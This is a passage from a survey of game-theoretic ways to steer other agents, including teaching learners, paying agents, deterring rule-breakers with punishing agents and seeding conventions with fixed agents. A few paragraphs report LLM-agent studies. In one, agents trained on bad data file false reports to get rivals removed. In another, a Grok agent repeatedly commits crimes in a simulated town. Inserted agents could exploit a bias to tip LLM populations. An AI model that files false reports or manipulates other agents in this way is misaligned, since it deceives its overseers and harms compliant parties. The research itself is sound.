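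If the teammate sometimes acts at random, the leader may need a different target. In one game where each player has four actions, the best outcome is worth 100, but the average payoff in its row is 84.5. Another outcome is worth 99, in a row that averages 86.75. The leader controls only the row, so the second target becomes better for the team once the teammate acts at random more than about 31% of the time. Stone and colleagues found that, when the teammate had a three-move memory, the path to the target that lost the least payoff shrank from ten steps to eight when he acted at random 10% of the time, and to three at 30%. At 40%, the leader did better by aiming for the outcome worth 99.

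All these losses are one-off. In the first example, the leader gives up 52 points whether the pair then plays for a hundred rounds or a million. But the teammate knows the payoffs and shares the leader's interests, and the student in the block-pushing game does neither.

### Paying for behaviour instead

A designer with money can promise to pay agents for certain outcomes. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, ask how little she can spend if the agents trust her promises and she assumes only that they avoid dominated actions. She can't fine them, forbid any action or change the rules of the game.

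Sometimes the designer doesn't have to spend anything. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent gets 6 for using the fast one alone and 4 for using the slow one alone. If both choose the same provider, each gets half as much. The designer wants them to choose different providers, so she promises to pay the first agent 10 if both choose the fast one and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast provider is then the first agent's best choice whatever the second does, and the slow provider is the second agent's best choice whatever the first does. They therefore choose different providers, and she doesn't have to pay either of them.

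In general, the lowest price of an outcome is the sum of what each agent could gain by deviating from it alone, so the price is zero exactly when the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. When both agents push the block hard, either could gain 3 by pushing gently, so the price is 6 a round if strangers own both agents. If the designer controls one agent, she has to pay only the other, and the price falls to 3 a round. The student's cooperation in the 1996 dilemma also has a price of 3 a round if the teacher cooperates. A flat bonus would have to be more than 7. The designer still has to promise a bonus that large in case the student cooperates and the teacher defects, but she never has to pay it if the teacher always cooperates.

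Promises that never lead to a payment don't work on a student who learns only from what he receives. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies how much a mediator, who has the same role as a principal, has to pay learners.

Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the target is an equilibrium in which each player sticks to one action. The mediator gives each player a small bonus α for playing their part, plus 1 more if any other player fails to play theirs. The extra 1 covers the most a player could lose by playing their part when others don't, so playing it is always better by at least α. By the same argument as for a fixed lesson with a margin, a player with regret R departs from the target at most R/α times.

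A large bonus is expensive, but a small one allows more departures, and the mediator must compensate the other players for each one. If regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds T, the best compromise makes the average payment shrink as T^(−1/4). The total still grows as T^(3/4), so a game 16 times as long requires about eight times the total payment. The guarantee becomes useful only in very long games. With two players whose regret is at most √T, it limits the average payment to each player to 0.57 per round over 10,000 rounds, more than half the highest payoff in the game, and to 0.057 over 100 million rounds.

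Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough for every game and every set of no-regret learners. Their example is a coordination game in which the players could settle on a worse or a better outcome. After an initial period, the players choose the worse outcome whenever the mediator's offers leave it stable. When her offers make it unstable, they choose actions that make her pay more than half a unit. Her budget covers this only a limited number of times, so the players spend almost the whole game at the worse outcome, and their regret stays low throughout.

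A temporary change can still be enough for the learners Yang and colleagues study, because they follow a known rule that keeps them at the new outcome once they have reached it. Players known only to have low regret might return to the old outcome as soon as the money stops.

If the target is not an equilibrium, the payments can't shrink to zero. A mediator who wants both agents to keep pushing hard has to go on paying about 3 a round to each agent she doesn't control, which may be worthwhile if she values the extra distance enough. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang and colleagues allow for this by having the principal maximise her own benefit minus what she pays. The total payment can then grow in proportion to the length of the game. They prove that a principal who starts without knowing the agents' payoffs can still approach the best long-run result available to one who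 knows them exactly.

That principal sees every agent's action in every round. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* considers a mediator who doesn't know the players' payoffs and, in games with several stages, sees only the course that play takes. She can still steer them to the equilibrium she likes best if they have low regret under each of the signals she sends. But her average payment is guaranteed to shrink only as about T^(−1/8), so the game has to be around 256 times as long to halve that bound.

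## Deterring rational agents from breaking a social law

Most of the methods so far shape a learner through the outcomes it experiences. The other half of the 1996 theory concerns agents that already know the game and act to maximise their expected payoff, like the warehouse robot whose designer ignored the rules. A threat alone can deter such an agent, so Brafman and Tennenholtz propose that the designer build some punishing agents and make their program public. If she builds enough of them, breaking the rules would lower an agent's expected payoff, so no rational agent does it and the punishing agents never have to punish.

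### The random-matching game

In each round of the model, two randomly chosen agents from a population play a fixed game. Every agent is equally likely to meet any other and to take either role. The designer chooses an efficient pair of actions as the social law, meaning a pair that gives the two players the highest possible total payoff. Because each agent expects to play both roles equally often, no other arrangement could give every agent a higher expected payoff.

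The main example is another prisoner's dilemma:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −10, 10 |
| **Defect** | 10, −10 | −5, −5 |

The law requires agents to cooperate. An agent that defects against a law-abiding partner gets 10 instead of 2, and the partner gets −10. Brafman and Tennenholtz point out that the law creates this opportunity, since an outsider can use it to predict how the others will behave.

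Conforming agents follow the law whoever they meet. Punishing agents also follow it until they see or hear of a violation, and from then on they try to keep the violator's payoff low. Law-breakers, which the 1996 paper calls malicious agents, do whatever gives them the highest payoff. Punishing agents need a more complex program, because they have to detect violations and switch strategies, so the designer wants only as many as it takes to deter violations.

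### The harshest punishment

A punishing agent ignores its own payoff and tries only to lower the law-breaker's. Brafman and Tennenholtz express this as a zero-sum game with the same actions, which they call the projected game. The punisher's payoff in it is the negative of what the law-breaker gets in the original game:

| | Law-breaker cooperates | Law-breaker defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Punisher cooperates** | −2 | −10 |
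| **Punisher defects** | 10 | 5 |

In the equilibrium of this game both defect. The punisher's payoff is 5, which means that the law-breaker gets −5.

Their theorem is that the punisher's equilibrium strategy in the projected game is the harshest punishment it can guarantee. The law-breaker can't get more than its equilibrium payoff against this strategy, and it can guarantee itself that payoff by playing its own equilibrium strategy. The harshest punishment therefore holds the law-breaker to its security level. In a game like matching pennies, this punishment is a random mixture of actions. If the two roles differ, the designer solves one projected game for each.

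### How many punishing agents the designer needs

Suppose there are n agents, p of them punishing agents, and one agent is deciding whether to break the law. The best case for it is that all the remaining agents conform. Let b and b′ be the most it can get in each role from a partner who follows the law, v and v′ the values of the two projected games, and e and e′ the payoffs of the two roles under the law. Breaking the law is unprofitable if

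(n − 1 − p)/(n − 1) × (b + b′) − p/(n − 1) × (v + v′) < e + e′

The left side is twice a law-breaker's average payoff per round, and the right side is twice the average for obeying. In the example, b and b′ are 10, v and v′ are 5, and e and e′ are 2. If x is the share of punishing agents among those a law-breaker can meet, the condition is 20(1 − x) − 10x < 4, so x must be above 8/15. With 101 agents, each can meet 100 others, so the designer needs at least 54 punishing agents. A law-breaker then averages 1.90 a round, less than the 2 it would get by obeying. With 53 punishing agents, it would average 2.05.

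The designer needs so many punishing agents because a law-breaker gains 8 from each encounter with a conforming agent and loses only 7 from each encounter with a punishing one.

### Choosing among equally good laws

The number also depends on which law she chooses. Brafman and Tennenholtz change the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 0. Three pairs of actions then give the highest total payoff, zero: mutual cooperation and the two in which only one player cooperates.

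| Law | Most a law-breaker can get from a conforming partner, by role | Punishing agents needed among 100 others |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 10 and 10 | 67 |
| Only the first player cooperates | −5 and 10 | 34 |

Under the asymmetric law, the second player gets 10 by obeying and can't gain by defecting. The first player can gain only 5 by defecting, which raises its payoff from −10 to −5. The average gain from defecting therefore falls from 10 to 2.5, and the share of punishing agents needs to exceed only one third instead of two thirds.

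This saving relies on every agent playing both roles equally often, which Brafman and Tennenholtz acknowledge as a limitation of their model. An agent that had to be the first player in more than three quarters of its games would average less than −5 by obeying. It could guarantee itself −5 by always defecting, so no number of punishing agents would deter it from breaking this law.

### The threat in a society without a designer

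The fraction 8/15 also appears if two players play the first version of this dilemma forever and each threatens to defect permanently after any defection. A player who defects gains 8 once and then loses 7 in every later round. If it values each round at δ times the one before, it gains nothing overall by defecting when 8 is at most 7δ/(1 − δ), which means δ is at least 8/15. The player weighs the present against the future, just as a law-breaker in the designer's population weighs encounters with conforming agents against encounters with punishing ones.

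The two-player threat is a simple case of the folk theorem, which states that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than its security level. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, points out that the patience such threats require doesn't depend on the number of players, provided everyone sees everything, which is seldom realistic in a large society.

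If each player sees only its own partner's move and doesn't know who the partner is, players can still sustain cooperation by contagion. Anyone who meets a defector starts to defect, and the defection spreads until it reaches the player who started it. But Wolitzky reports a theorem that if each player has some small, independent chance of being an agent that always defects, the average payoff in a large enough population stays close to the mutual defection payoff, however patient the players are. One more defector hardly changes what everyone else does, so a rational player loses little by always defecting too. The result is the same if players recognise each other but meet any particular partner too rarely.

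Cooperation becomes possible again if partners can gossip about everyone else's standing. Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that the punishing agents already have this information, because they observe every game or hear of its outcome. Their result depends on this assumption as much as on the number of punishing agents.

They also assume that the punishing agents will punish, because the designer has hardwired them to. In the dilemma even a selfish agent would punish, since defecting against a known defector brings it −5 and cooperating brings −10. In other games, punishing may leave the punisher worse off. Wolitzky describes a model in which specialised enforcers lose something by punishing. An enforcer would have no reason to act if everyone stopped cooperating after a violation whether or not it punished the offender, so the best arrangement makes future cooperation depend on the enforcer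 having done so. A designer who writes the enforcer's program does not need this incentive.

### Missed violations and false accusations

If punishment is permanent, a single false accusation removes a law-abiding agent's reason to obey, because the agent will be punished whatever it does. If the risk of a false accusation is 1% in each round, there is an even chance that one will have occurred by round 69.

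Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, study a large population in which agents see their partners' records of successful and failed matches. A match fails if either partner defects, and sometimes when both cooperate. The record doesn't show who was at fault. Under the best strategies they find, not every failure turns an agent into a permanent defector, but the punishment still spreads because an innocent agent who meets a defector also gets a failure on its record.

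The temptation to defect, measured as a multiple of what mutual cooperation gains over mutual defection, limits how much cooperation survives. If 10% of cooperative matches fail, their formula allows cooperation in at most 94% of matches when the temptation is 0.2, at most 69% when it is 0.5, and none when it is above about 0.52. The temptation is 8/7 in Brafman and Tennenholtz's first example, where the designer can enforce cooperation only because her agents know who broke the law.

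In practice, enforcers may have to rely on reports to learn who broke the law, and rivals can file false ones. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulated language-model agents that competed as marketers, chatbot services or fishing companies and could report each other for breaking the rules. Half the agents in the main experiment were models trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these settings. When every report led to the accused agent's removal, these agents filed false reports against competitors in the marketing and chatbot settings, and the system removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators.

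Ye and Steinhardt got better results by weighting each report by the reporter's reliability, which they calculate as

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

where v is the number of its reports that a checking model accepted, f is the number it rejected, and k sets the severity. With k = 3, a newcomer starts at 0.67, falls to 0.33 after one false report and to 0.17 after two. Among five ways of handling reports, this one came first or second in 11 of 12 settings. Removing anyone who filed a false report worked better against the most blatant abusers, but it also removed honest agents who had made a mistake.

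### Do real agents respond to the threat?

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested deterrence in a simulated town of ten agents, all running one of xAI's Grok models. Agents could report crimes such as theft and intimidation. In the first version, a true report led to a sanction only with a probability taken from Australian crime statistics. In the second, a signed record of every action proved each true report, and the agents' instructions mentioned this. Over five runs of each version, the agents committed 154 crimes in the first and 118 in the second.

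One agent, whose profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict", committed 86% of these crimes. It received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. The threat was also too weak to deter a rational agent. By Hyland-Wood and colleagues' rough estimate, an offender gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 for a proven report. Victims and witnesses reported only a third of crimes, so the expected loss was only about 69 points per crime, even if every report was proven. For intimidation to lose the offender influence on average, more than 38% of crimes would have had to lead to a sanction.

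A heavier penalty might still not have stopped the main offender, because its profile asked for conflict and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. The corollary assumes that the designer knows what the law-breaker values. Crimes by the other nine agents fell from 28 to 11 when proof was certain. Hyland-Wood and colleagues can't separate the effect of the proof from the effect of announcing it, although the announcement is what is supposed to deter a rational agent. The runs varied widely, and the researchers were testing their own record-keeping system.

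When that system blocked criminal actions before they took effect, there were no crimes. A designer who controls the platform should therefore prevent violations instead of punishing them, but one who controls only some of the agents can't block actions this way.

Punishment can also fail when it is left to the agents' own judgement. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which language-model agents contribute to a shared pot and can then pay to punish each other. Punishment slightly lowered contributions instead of sustaining them, and agents who contributed more were punished more.

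### Law-breakers that act together

Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that law-breakers are "loners" who don't act as a team. Teaming up wouldn't raise the total that law-breakers earn when they play each other, since the law already gives any pair its highest total payoff, but it can make them harder to get to obey the law again.

Suppose the 47 non-punishing agents in a population of 101 form a gang, cooperating with each other and defecting against everyone else. Each averages −1.78 a round, though each would get 2 if they all obeyed the law. But a member who leaves alone and cooperates with everyone averages −3.52, even if the punishing agents forgive it at once, because its former partners now defect against it. Rational agents wouldn't set up such a gang, but one that existed before the punishing agents arrived could last. The designer can break it up by changing the law so that any agent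 may defect against a known law-breaker. A member who leaves can then defect against the gang and averages −1.22, which is better than staying.

### When the threat is not yet believed

The calculation also assumes that outsiders know what the punishing agents will do. If 54 of the 100 other agents are punishing agents, an agent that is less than about 98.8% sure they will punish does better by breaking the law. With more punishing agents, an agent can be less sure and still do better by obeying. If all 100 others were punishing agents, it would only need to think punishment slightly more likely than not.

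Announcing punishing agents that don't exist is risky, because a single violation exposes the bluff. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *Superstition and rational learning*, argue that some false beliefs about punishment can persist even among patient, rational learners. Their example is the Code of Hammurabi, which judged some accusations by whether someone survived in the river. Such beliefs are more likely to last if they concern events two or more steps away from normal behaviour, but the bluff concerns an event only one step away.

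If the punishing agents are real, they can make others believe their threat by carrying it out. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9*, explains this with a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors, one at a time. If a competitor enters the market, the store can fight, in which case each loses 1, or accommodate it, in which case the store gets nothing and the competitor gets, say, 1. The store does best if the competitor stays out. If everyone knows that the store is rational and the series is finite, the threat to fight isn't credible. The store has no reason to fight the last competitor, so it gains nothing by fighting the one before, and so on back to the first. All of them therefore enter, by the same reasoning that rules out cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

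A small doubt about the store's motives changes this. Suppose that competitors initially think there is a 1% chance that the store is committed to fighting every time. A competitor enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most 50%. Whenever the store fights an entrant, the other competitors use Bayes' rule to update their estimate of the chance that the store is committed, and this estimate at least doubles. An estimate of 1% can double only six times without exceeding 100%, so a store that always fights will face at most six entrants. If the initial estimate is one in a million, it will face at most 19.

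A designer whose agents aren't yet known to punish can therefore establish the threat with limited losses, but she has to carry it out several times first. The argument works for opponents who each play once. A patient opponent who meets the same punisher repeatedly may keep resisting, because it may suspect that the punisher will punish it even after it gives in. Wolitzky also describes a result that reputations eventually fade when others observe a player's actions with noise. This doesn't apply to a hardwired agent, because the result concerns a player who only imitates commitment and gains by occasionally lapsing.

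### Cheaper punishments

The harshest punishment can needlessly endanger people or lower the punisher's own payoff. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, consider a self-driving car whose harshest response to a rude driver would be to crash into him or block him forever. They propose that the punisher assume the other player will respond as well as he can, and choose the strategy that maximizes its own payoff while keeping his at or below a chosen cap θ. With no cap, this is ordinary Stackelberg commitment. When the cap equals the other player's security level, the strategy inflicts the harshest punishment with the least loss to the punisher.

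In the prisoner's dilemma, punishing less severely would not help the punisher, because defecting is already its best reply to a defector. In games where harsher punishment lowers the punisher's own payoff, the designer can use milder punishment with more punishing agents. With the payoffs of the first example, capping a law-breaker's payoff at θ requires punishing agents to make up more than 8/(10 − θ) of the other agents. This threshold is 8/15 for a cap of −5 and 4/5 for a cap of 0.

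For turn-based games without chance events, Cooper and colleagues adapt an efficient method for computing Stackelberg strategies, and the cap doesn't increase the method's computational complexity. The problem is NP-hard when players move simultaneously at many stages.

An experiment tested the method on people in an online game. In each round, a participant and a self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and whoever started closer had the right of way. The participant earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds it took to cross. If the participant forced his way onto the bridge, the car backed off. In the control group, the car did this every time. In the other group, it responded in the next round by driving onto the bridge and blocking it for 18 seconds, which reduced the participant's earnings for that round to 2 cents.

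All 16 people in the control group who bullied the car once did so again. In the punished group, 14 of 31 stopped after the first time, a difference that would arise by chance about once in 600 experiments. The car also honked when bullied and while punishing, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of losing money. Participants' comments suggest, though, that the money mattered most.

In Cooper and colleagues' simplified model of the game, a driver gets about 12 cents by crossing first and 10 by waiting, so bullying gains him about 2 cents. The punishment costs him at least 8. A much milder penalty would deter a driver who knew the car's program, but these participants had to notice the penalty and work out its cause.

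### Deterrence and teaching compared

| | Deterrence | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| **What the other agent must know** | The game, the law and what the punishing agents will do | Only the payoffs it receives, though remembering its last move helps |
| **Whether punishment is carried out** | Never, if every agent believes the threat and nobody makes mistakes | Often while the student learns, and again when he explores, unless a fixed way of playing is enough |
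| **What the designer must know** | The payoffs, the make-up of the population and who broke the law | The student's payoffs and, for harder lessons, his moves and something about how he learns |
| **How it fails** | Too few punishing agents, doubt about the threat, wrong accusations, or agents that don't mind the penalty | The student can't connect a punishment with its cause, explores too much or too little, or has a regret guarantee that rules the lesson out |

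Brafman and Tennenholtz see a common principle behind the two methods. In both, the controlled agents use reward and punishment to change how the other agent values its own actions. They suggest that a designer first find out what determines those values and then which of those factors she can control. They doubt the two problems share a more specific technique.

The principle fits best when a patient Q-learner with memory plays against tit-for-tat. If it explores enough, its estimates approach the values that a rational agent would calculate from the teacher's program, so teaching it has the same effect as threatening a rational agent. The principle fits the blind Q-learner less well, because that learner cooperates only when it misjudges what defecting would earn. A punishment that comes one round late would deter a rational agent from defecting, but it can discourage the blind Q-learner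 from cooperating. The principle identifies what the designer has to change, but she also needs to know how the agent forms its values before she can choose her moves.

A threat can also go untested among learners. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) studies pairs of learning agents that take turns making proposals and can veto each other's. The agents may agree most of the time under punishment rules they rarely test, so frequent agreement is weak evidence that either would carry out the punishment. Cooper and colleagues' drivers needed both methods. They learned about the car's threat by suffering the penalty, and many then avoided it.

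## Establishing a convention in a population of learners

Agents that punish violations deter outsiders who can work out how much a violation would lower their payoff. If the outsiders are learners who meet at random, the designer can instead have her own agents always play the option she wants, so that the learners find out from experience that matching it gives them a higher payoff. This suits conventions that each agent follows because most others do, such as which side of the road to drive on. These fixed agents don't have to detect violations or punish anyone. The number of fixed agents she needs depends on the payoffs, how the others learn, who meets whom, and whether a convention already exists.

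### When the new option becomes the best response

Suppose that agents meet in random pairs and that all the learners currently play an old option, while the designer wants them to play a new one. A learner's payoffs are:

| | Partner plays old | Partner plays new |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner plays old** | a | 0 |
| **Learner plays new** | 0 | b |

Let s be the share of fixed agents among the partners a learner can meet. If everyone else still plays the old option, he averages (1 − s)a from the old option and sb from the new one. The new option is his best response when

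s > a / (a + b)

The threshold is one half if the two options pay the same, and one quarter if the new option pays three times as much. In a population of 101, where each agent can meet 100 others, the designer needs at least 51 fixed agents in the first case and 26 in the second. A penalty for mismatches moves the threshold towards one half. With payoffs of 1 and 3, for example, a loss of 1 for each mismatch raises it from one quarter to one third.

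To a single learner, this population looks like one teacher who plays a fixed random mixture, so the method is a form of preemption. But here each learner who switches makes the new option more attractive to the rest, so if the first learner benefits from switching, the last benefits even more. Above the threshold, the new option is better by a fixed margin whatever the other learners do, so the earlier limit on how often a no-regret learner can miss a lesson applies to each of them.

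### Why a smaller share can be enough

This calculation assumes that learners know exactly how many agents play each option. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) uses a model in which each agent remembers only a limited number of recent moves and plays whichever option was more common among them. The two options have equal payoffs, so the simple calculation would put the threshold at one half. According to the paper's *Supplementary Materials* (2018), if the other agents remember four moves, the fixed agents win with just over 10% of the population. They win with 24.2% if the others remember 12 moves, and with 40% if they remember 100.

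The reason is that small samples are often misleading. Suppose that fixed agents make up 25% of a large population, and that learners remember 12 moves and break ties with a coin toss. A typical learner has seen the new option three times, but about 3.4% of learners have by chance seen it often enough to choose it. Their choices raise the share of agents playing it to about 27.6%, which in turn raises the proportion of learners choosing it to 5.4%. This continues until everyone has switched. With 20% fixed agents, the increase soon stops, and only about 1.6% of learners play the new option at any one time. Chance helps the designer because it sometimes moves learners to the new option but never moves her fixed agents back to the old one.

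Noisy choices have a similar effect. Suppose agents get 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, and learners know what share of the population currently plays each option but choose by the Boltzmann rule at temperature 0.25. If everyone else plays the old option, a learner tries the new one only 1.8% of the time. Fixed agents raise the new option's average payoff, so learners try it more often, which raises its payoff further. Most learners switch to the new option once fixed agents make up about 16% of the population. Above a temperature of 0.5, learners choose too randomly to sustain either convention without fixed agents.

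The threshold falls further if the new option also has a higher payoff. When the payoff is twice as high, the simple calculation gives a threshold of one third, but less than 10% was enough in Centola and colleagues' simulations with a memory of 12 moves.

### A tipping point among people

Centola and colleagues then tested their prediction on 194 people, recruited online and divided into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a program paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face, and each person typed a name for it. Both gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the experimenters' confederates began entering the same alternative name every time.

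In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of members, and by the last round only 6% of the other participants, on average, were using the new name. In the other five, the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and in each group most of the other participants adopted the new name. Two groups of the same size had opposite outcomes although they differed by only one confederate.

The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, which fits the model's prediction of about 24%. The researchers had estimated the memory length of 12 from earlier experiments on the same website, and they got a similar figure from the new data. But ten groups are too few to locate a tipping point precisely, and participants had no reason to care what they called a face. Centola and colleagues say that real conventions can be harder to change because people are attached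 to them, and that they don't expect 25% to be universal.

### Starting a convention is easier than overturning one

If there is no convention yet, a much smaller group can determine which one emerges. Sen and Airiau's *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning* (2007) proposed a model in which each agent learns from repeated games against many different partners. Franks, Griffiths and Jhumka report in *Manipulating convention emergence using influencer agents* (2012) that four fixed agents were enough in that work to lead a population of 3,000 to the option they played.

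That is about 0.13% of the population, far below the thresholds for overturning a convention. But at the start the learners are split almost evenly, and a small advantage for either option tends to grow. If 3,000 learners choose by tossing coins, chance typically moves the split by about 27 agents in a round. That is more than four fixed agents can move it, but they always move it in the same direction, while the direction of the chance shifts may change from round to round.

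In *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies*, Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2008) put 225 agents on a grid, where they played the driving game with nearby agents, earning 4 points if they matched and −1 if they didn't. One fixed agent did not make the learners agree any sooner, but two did. A third made little further difference, and a fourth sped up agreement again. The learning rule mattered much more. Without fixed agents, Q-learners agreed after about 100 rounds, while learners who best-responded to the frequencies of past moves took about 50,000.

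A few fixed agents are also easy to cancel out. When Mukherjee and colleagues used two fixed agents that drove on opposite sides, the learners still all settled on one side, but each side was equally likely. Even a learner next to a fixed agent could end up driving on the opposite side from it. A designer who relies on a few fixed agents therefore needs nobody else to have inserted a few with a different aim.

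Overturning a convention takes more agents, but the designer may not need them for long. *Destabilising Conventions using Temporary Interventions*, by Marchant, Griffiths and colleagues, studies such short-term interventions. Suppose the designer fixes 25 of 100 agents on the new convention, and both options have equal payoffs. Once well over half of the 75 learners have switched, she can withdraw her agents, because each learner then does best by matching the majority.

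### Where to place the fixed agents

In most real populations, agents meet some partners far more often than others, so a learner's choice depends on the share of fixed agents among its own neighbours. Suppose each agent on a large grid has four neighbours and best-responds to their current moves, and the new option pays slightly more than three times as much as the old one. A learner then switches if even one neighbour plays the new option. One fixed agent therefore converts its neighbours, they convert theirs, and the new option spreads across the whole grid. If 225 such agents met at random instead, the designer would need about 56 fixed agents.

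Franks and colleagues tested placement in a harder problem, with 10 billion possible conventions. Each of 1,000 agents had a lexicon that linked ten words to ten concepts, initially at random. Agents tried to communicate with their neighbours and copied parts of the neighbours' lexicons, preferring lexicons that were unambiguous and had worked well. The "influencer" agents all had the same perfect lexicon and never changed it. In a network where a few agents had very many connections, the results over 30 runs were:

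| Influencers | Placement | Runs in which their lexicon, or one differing in at most two words, became the most common |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fewest connections | 20% |
| 5 | Random | 46% |
| 5 | Most connections | 66% |
| 10 | Most connections | 100% |
| 100 | Random | 100% |

The designer could thus use a tenth as many agents by choosing the best-connected positions. However, she may not be able to see the whole network. *Limited Observations and Local Information in Convention Emergence* (Marchant and Griffiths, 2017) addresses this problem.

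A lexicon can become the most common without every agent adopting it. In this network, about three quarters of the agents ended up sharing the leading lexicon. In a second type of network, where most links were local, ten well-placed influencers again determined which lexicon was the most common, but in a typical run only 115 of the 1,000 agents shared it. A designer facing such a divided population may do better to place agents in each community. *The Effects of Fixed-Strategy Agents on Local Convention Emergence in Multi-agent Systems* reports that a few are enough to get a community to adopt their convention.

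The influencers' success also depended on the quality of their lexicon. Franks and colleagues gave the same perfect lexicon to ordinary agents, who were free to change it, and almost as many agents ended up agreeing on a lexicon as with influencers. The influencers added control over which lexicon the agents agreed on. When the influencers had a poor lexicon instead, fewer agents came to agree on any lexicon. A small group with a bad convention can therefore reduce agreement in a population even if few others adopt that convention.

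### Committed minorities among language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran a similar experiment with language-model agents. Most populations had 24 agents, all copies of one model. In each interaction, two agents picked one of two letters, and each gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents saw their last five interactions in the prompt but were not told that they belonged to a population. Every agent began with a memory in which everyone had used the same letter. A committed minority then used the other letter every time.

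The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% with Llama 3 (one agent in a population of 48) to 67% with Llama 2. With Llama 3.1, one of the two conventions collapsed without any committed agents. The payoffs were symmetric, so the simple threshold is one half in every case. Learners who followed the majority of their last five observations would tip at about 17%. With a memory of three, which Ashery and colleagues used for Llama 3, they would tip at about 11%. Neither the simple threshold nor the majority rule can explain such a wide range.

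The difference comes from a bias that appears only once the agents interact. On their first move, the agents chose the letters Q and M about equally often. But a Llama 3.1 agent that had failed to match twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Populations that started without a convention therefore tended to settle on M, and it took a larger minority to move a population away from M than towards it.

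A designer can't find this bias by testing one agent with an empty memory, so she has to measure the tipping point in a population like the one she wants to influence. The study's exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to current agents, because all four models are now old, each population contained only one model, and the agents met at random and chose between meaningless letters. Still, the study shows that payoffs and memory length may not be enough to predict how many committed agents are needed to tip a population. An attacker who inserts agents could exploit the same bias.

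### Deciding how many agents to control

For a convention, adding fixed agents achieves little until the population is close to its tipping point, when one more can tip the population into adopting it. A designer who is unsure of the threshold should therefore use more fixed agents than she expects to need. In other systems, the benefit grows gradually with each controlled agent, and she has to weigh it against the cost of adding more.

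*Hypernetwork-based approach for optimal composition design in partially controlled multi-agent systems* treats this as a two-level problem. At the upper level, the designer chooses how many agents to control and how to reward them. At the lower level, the controlled agents learn from those rewards while the others learn from their own. The designer can't judge an upper-level choice until she has solved the lower level, and the usual approach retrains all the agents for every number of controlled agents she considers.

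The paper avoids this with a hypernetwork, a neural network that produces the weights of another network. The hypernetwork takes the number of controlled agents and the reward setting as inputs and produces decision rules for both kinds of agent. Because it trains on all combinations at once, what it learns about 50 controlled agents also helps with 51. The designer can then compare the options by running simulations, without further training.

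The test case simulated taxi drivers in New York, based on weekday evening trips in May 2014. Drivers moved around a grid of 35 areas looking for passengers. Uncontrolled drivers tried to maximise their fares, while the platform paid controlled drivers by the hour and gave them less reward for going to areas with too many taxis. The designer's score combined the share of requests served with the share of fare income left after paying the controlled drivers.

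With 100 drivers and one weighting of these two aims, the score without any control was 0.471. The best choices raised it by between 0.7% and 13.9%, depending on the hourly wage. At $4 an hour, the best number to control was 55, for a gain of 7.3%. The benefit also depended on the total number of drivers:

| Total drivers | Change in requests served | Change in fares |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | +5.3% | −3.2% |
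| 100 | +16.4% | +1.5% |
| 200 | No noticeable change | No noticeable change |

With 60 drivers, every driver could find enough passengers anywhere, and with 200, even selfish drivers covered most of the demand. Control helped most with fleet sizes in between, when it mattered where each driver went.

The paper compares the hypernetwork with four ordinary networks: one that received only the state of the streets, one that also received the designer's choices, and a larger version of each. It measures how much a single driver could still gain by changing its behaviour, which is zero in a Nash equilibrium. This gain was close to zero with the hypernetwork for every number of controlled drivers, and clearly larger with the other networks. The result supports the hypernetwork's predictions of how selfish drivers would respond, but it doesn't show that other ways of choosing how many drivers to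 control would lead to a worse choice.

The method also assumes that the uncontrolled drivers have already adapted fully, so it leaves out how long they take to learn and which of several equilibria they reach. A designer who wants to establish a convention needs to know both.

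## Teaching people through play

People can learn from another player's moves too. In experiments already described, a program raised people's earnings through the way it divided a pool of money, and confederates changed the name a group used for a face. People can also teach through their own moves. In what economists call strategic teaching, a player accepts a lower payoff now to change what the other player will do later. To study it, economists have to distinguish deliberate sacrifices from mistakes.

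### A model with learners and teachers

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2002) proposed a model in which some players only adapt, while others are sophisticated. The adaptive players keep a score for each action. After each round, they credit the action they took with its payoff and every other action with a fixed fraction of what it would have earned. If the fraction is zero, they learn only from the payoffs they receive, as the blind Q-learner does. If the fraction is one, they respond to the other player's record of moves.

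Sophisticated players use this rule to forecast what the adaptive players will do. They also estimate, perhaps wrongly, how many of the others are sophisticated. Those who look several rounds ahead become teachers, because they choose the sequence of moves with the highest payoff, taking into account how the learners will react.

Camerer, Ho and Chong fitted the model to number-guessing contests and to trust games in which a borrower meets a series of lenders. It predicted choices better than a model with only adaptive players. In the trust games, it also did better than a version of the standard reputation theory, in which lenders estimate the chance that the borrower is a type who always repays. A borrower who repays in the early rounds can therefore be teaching lenders to lend, even if none of them thinks he might be that type.

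### Teachers in fixed pairs

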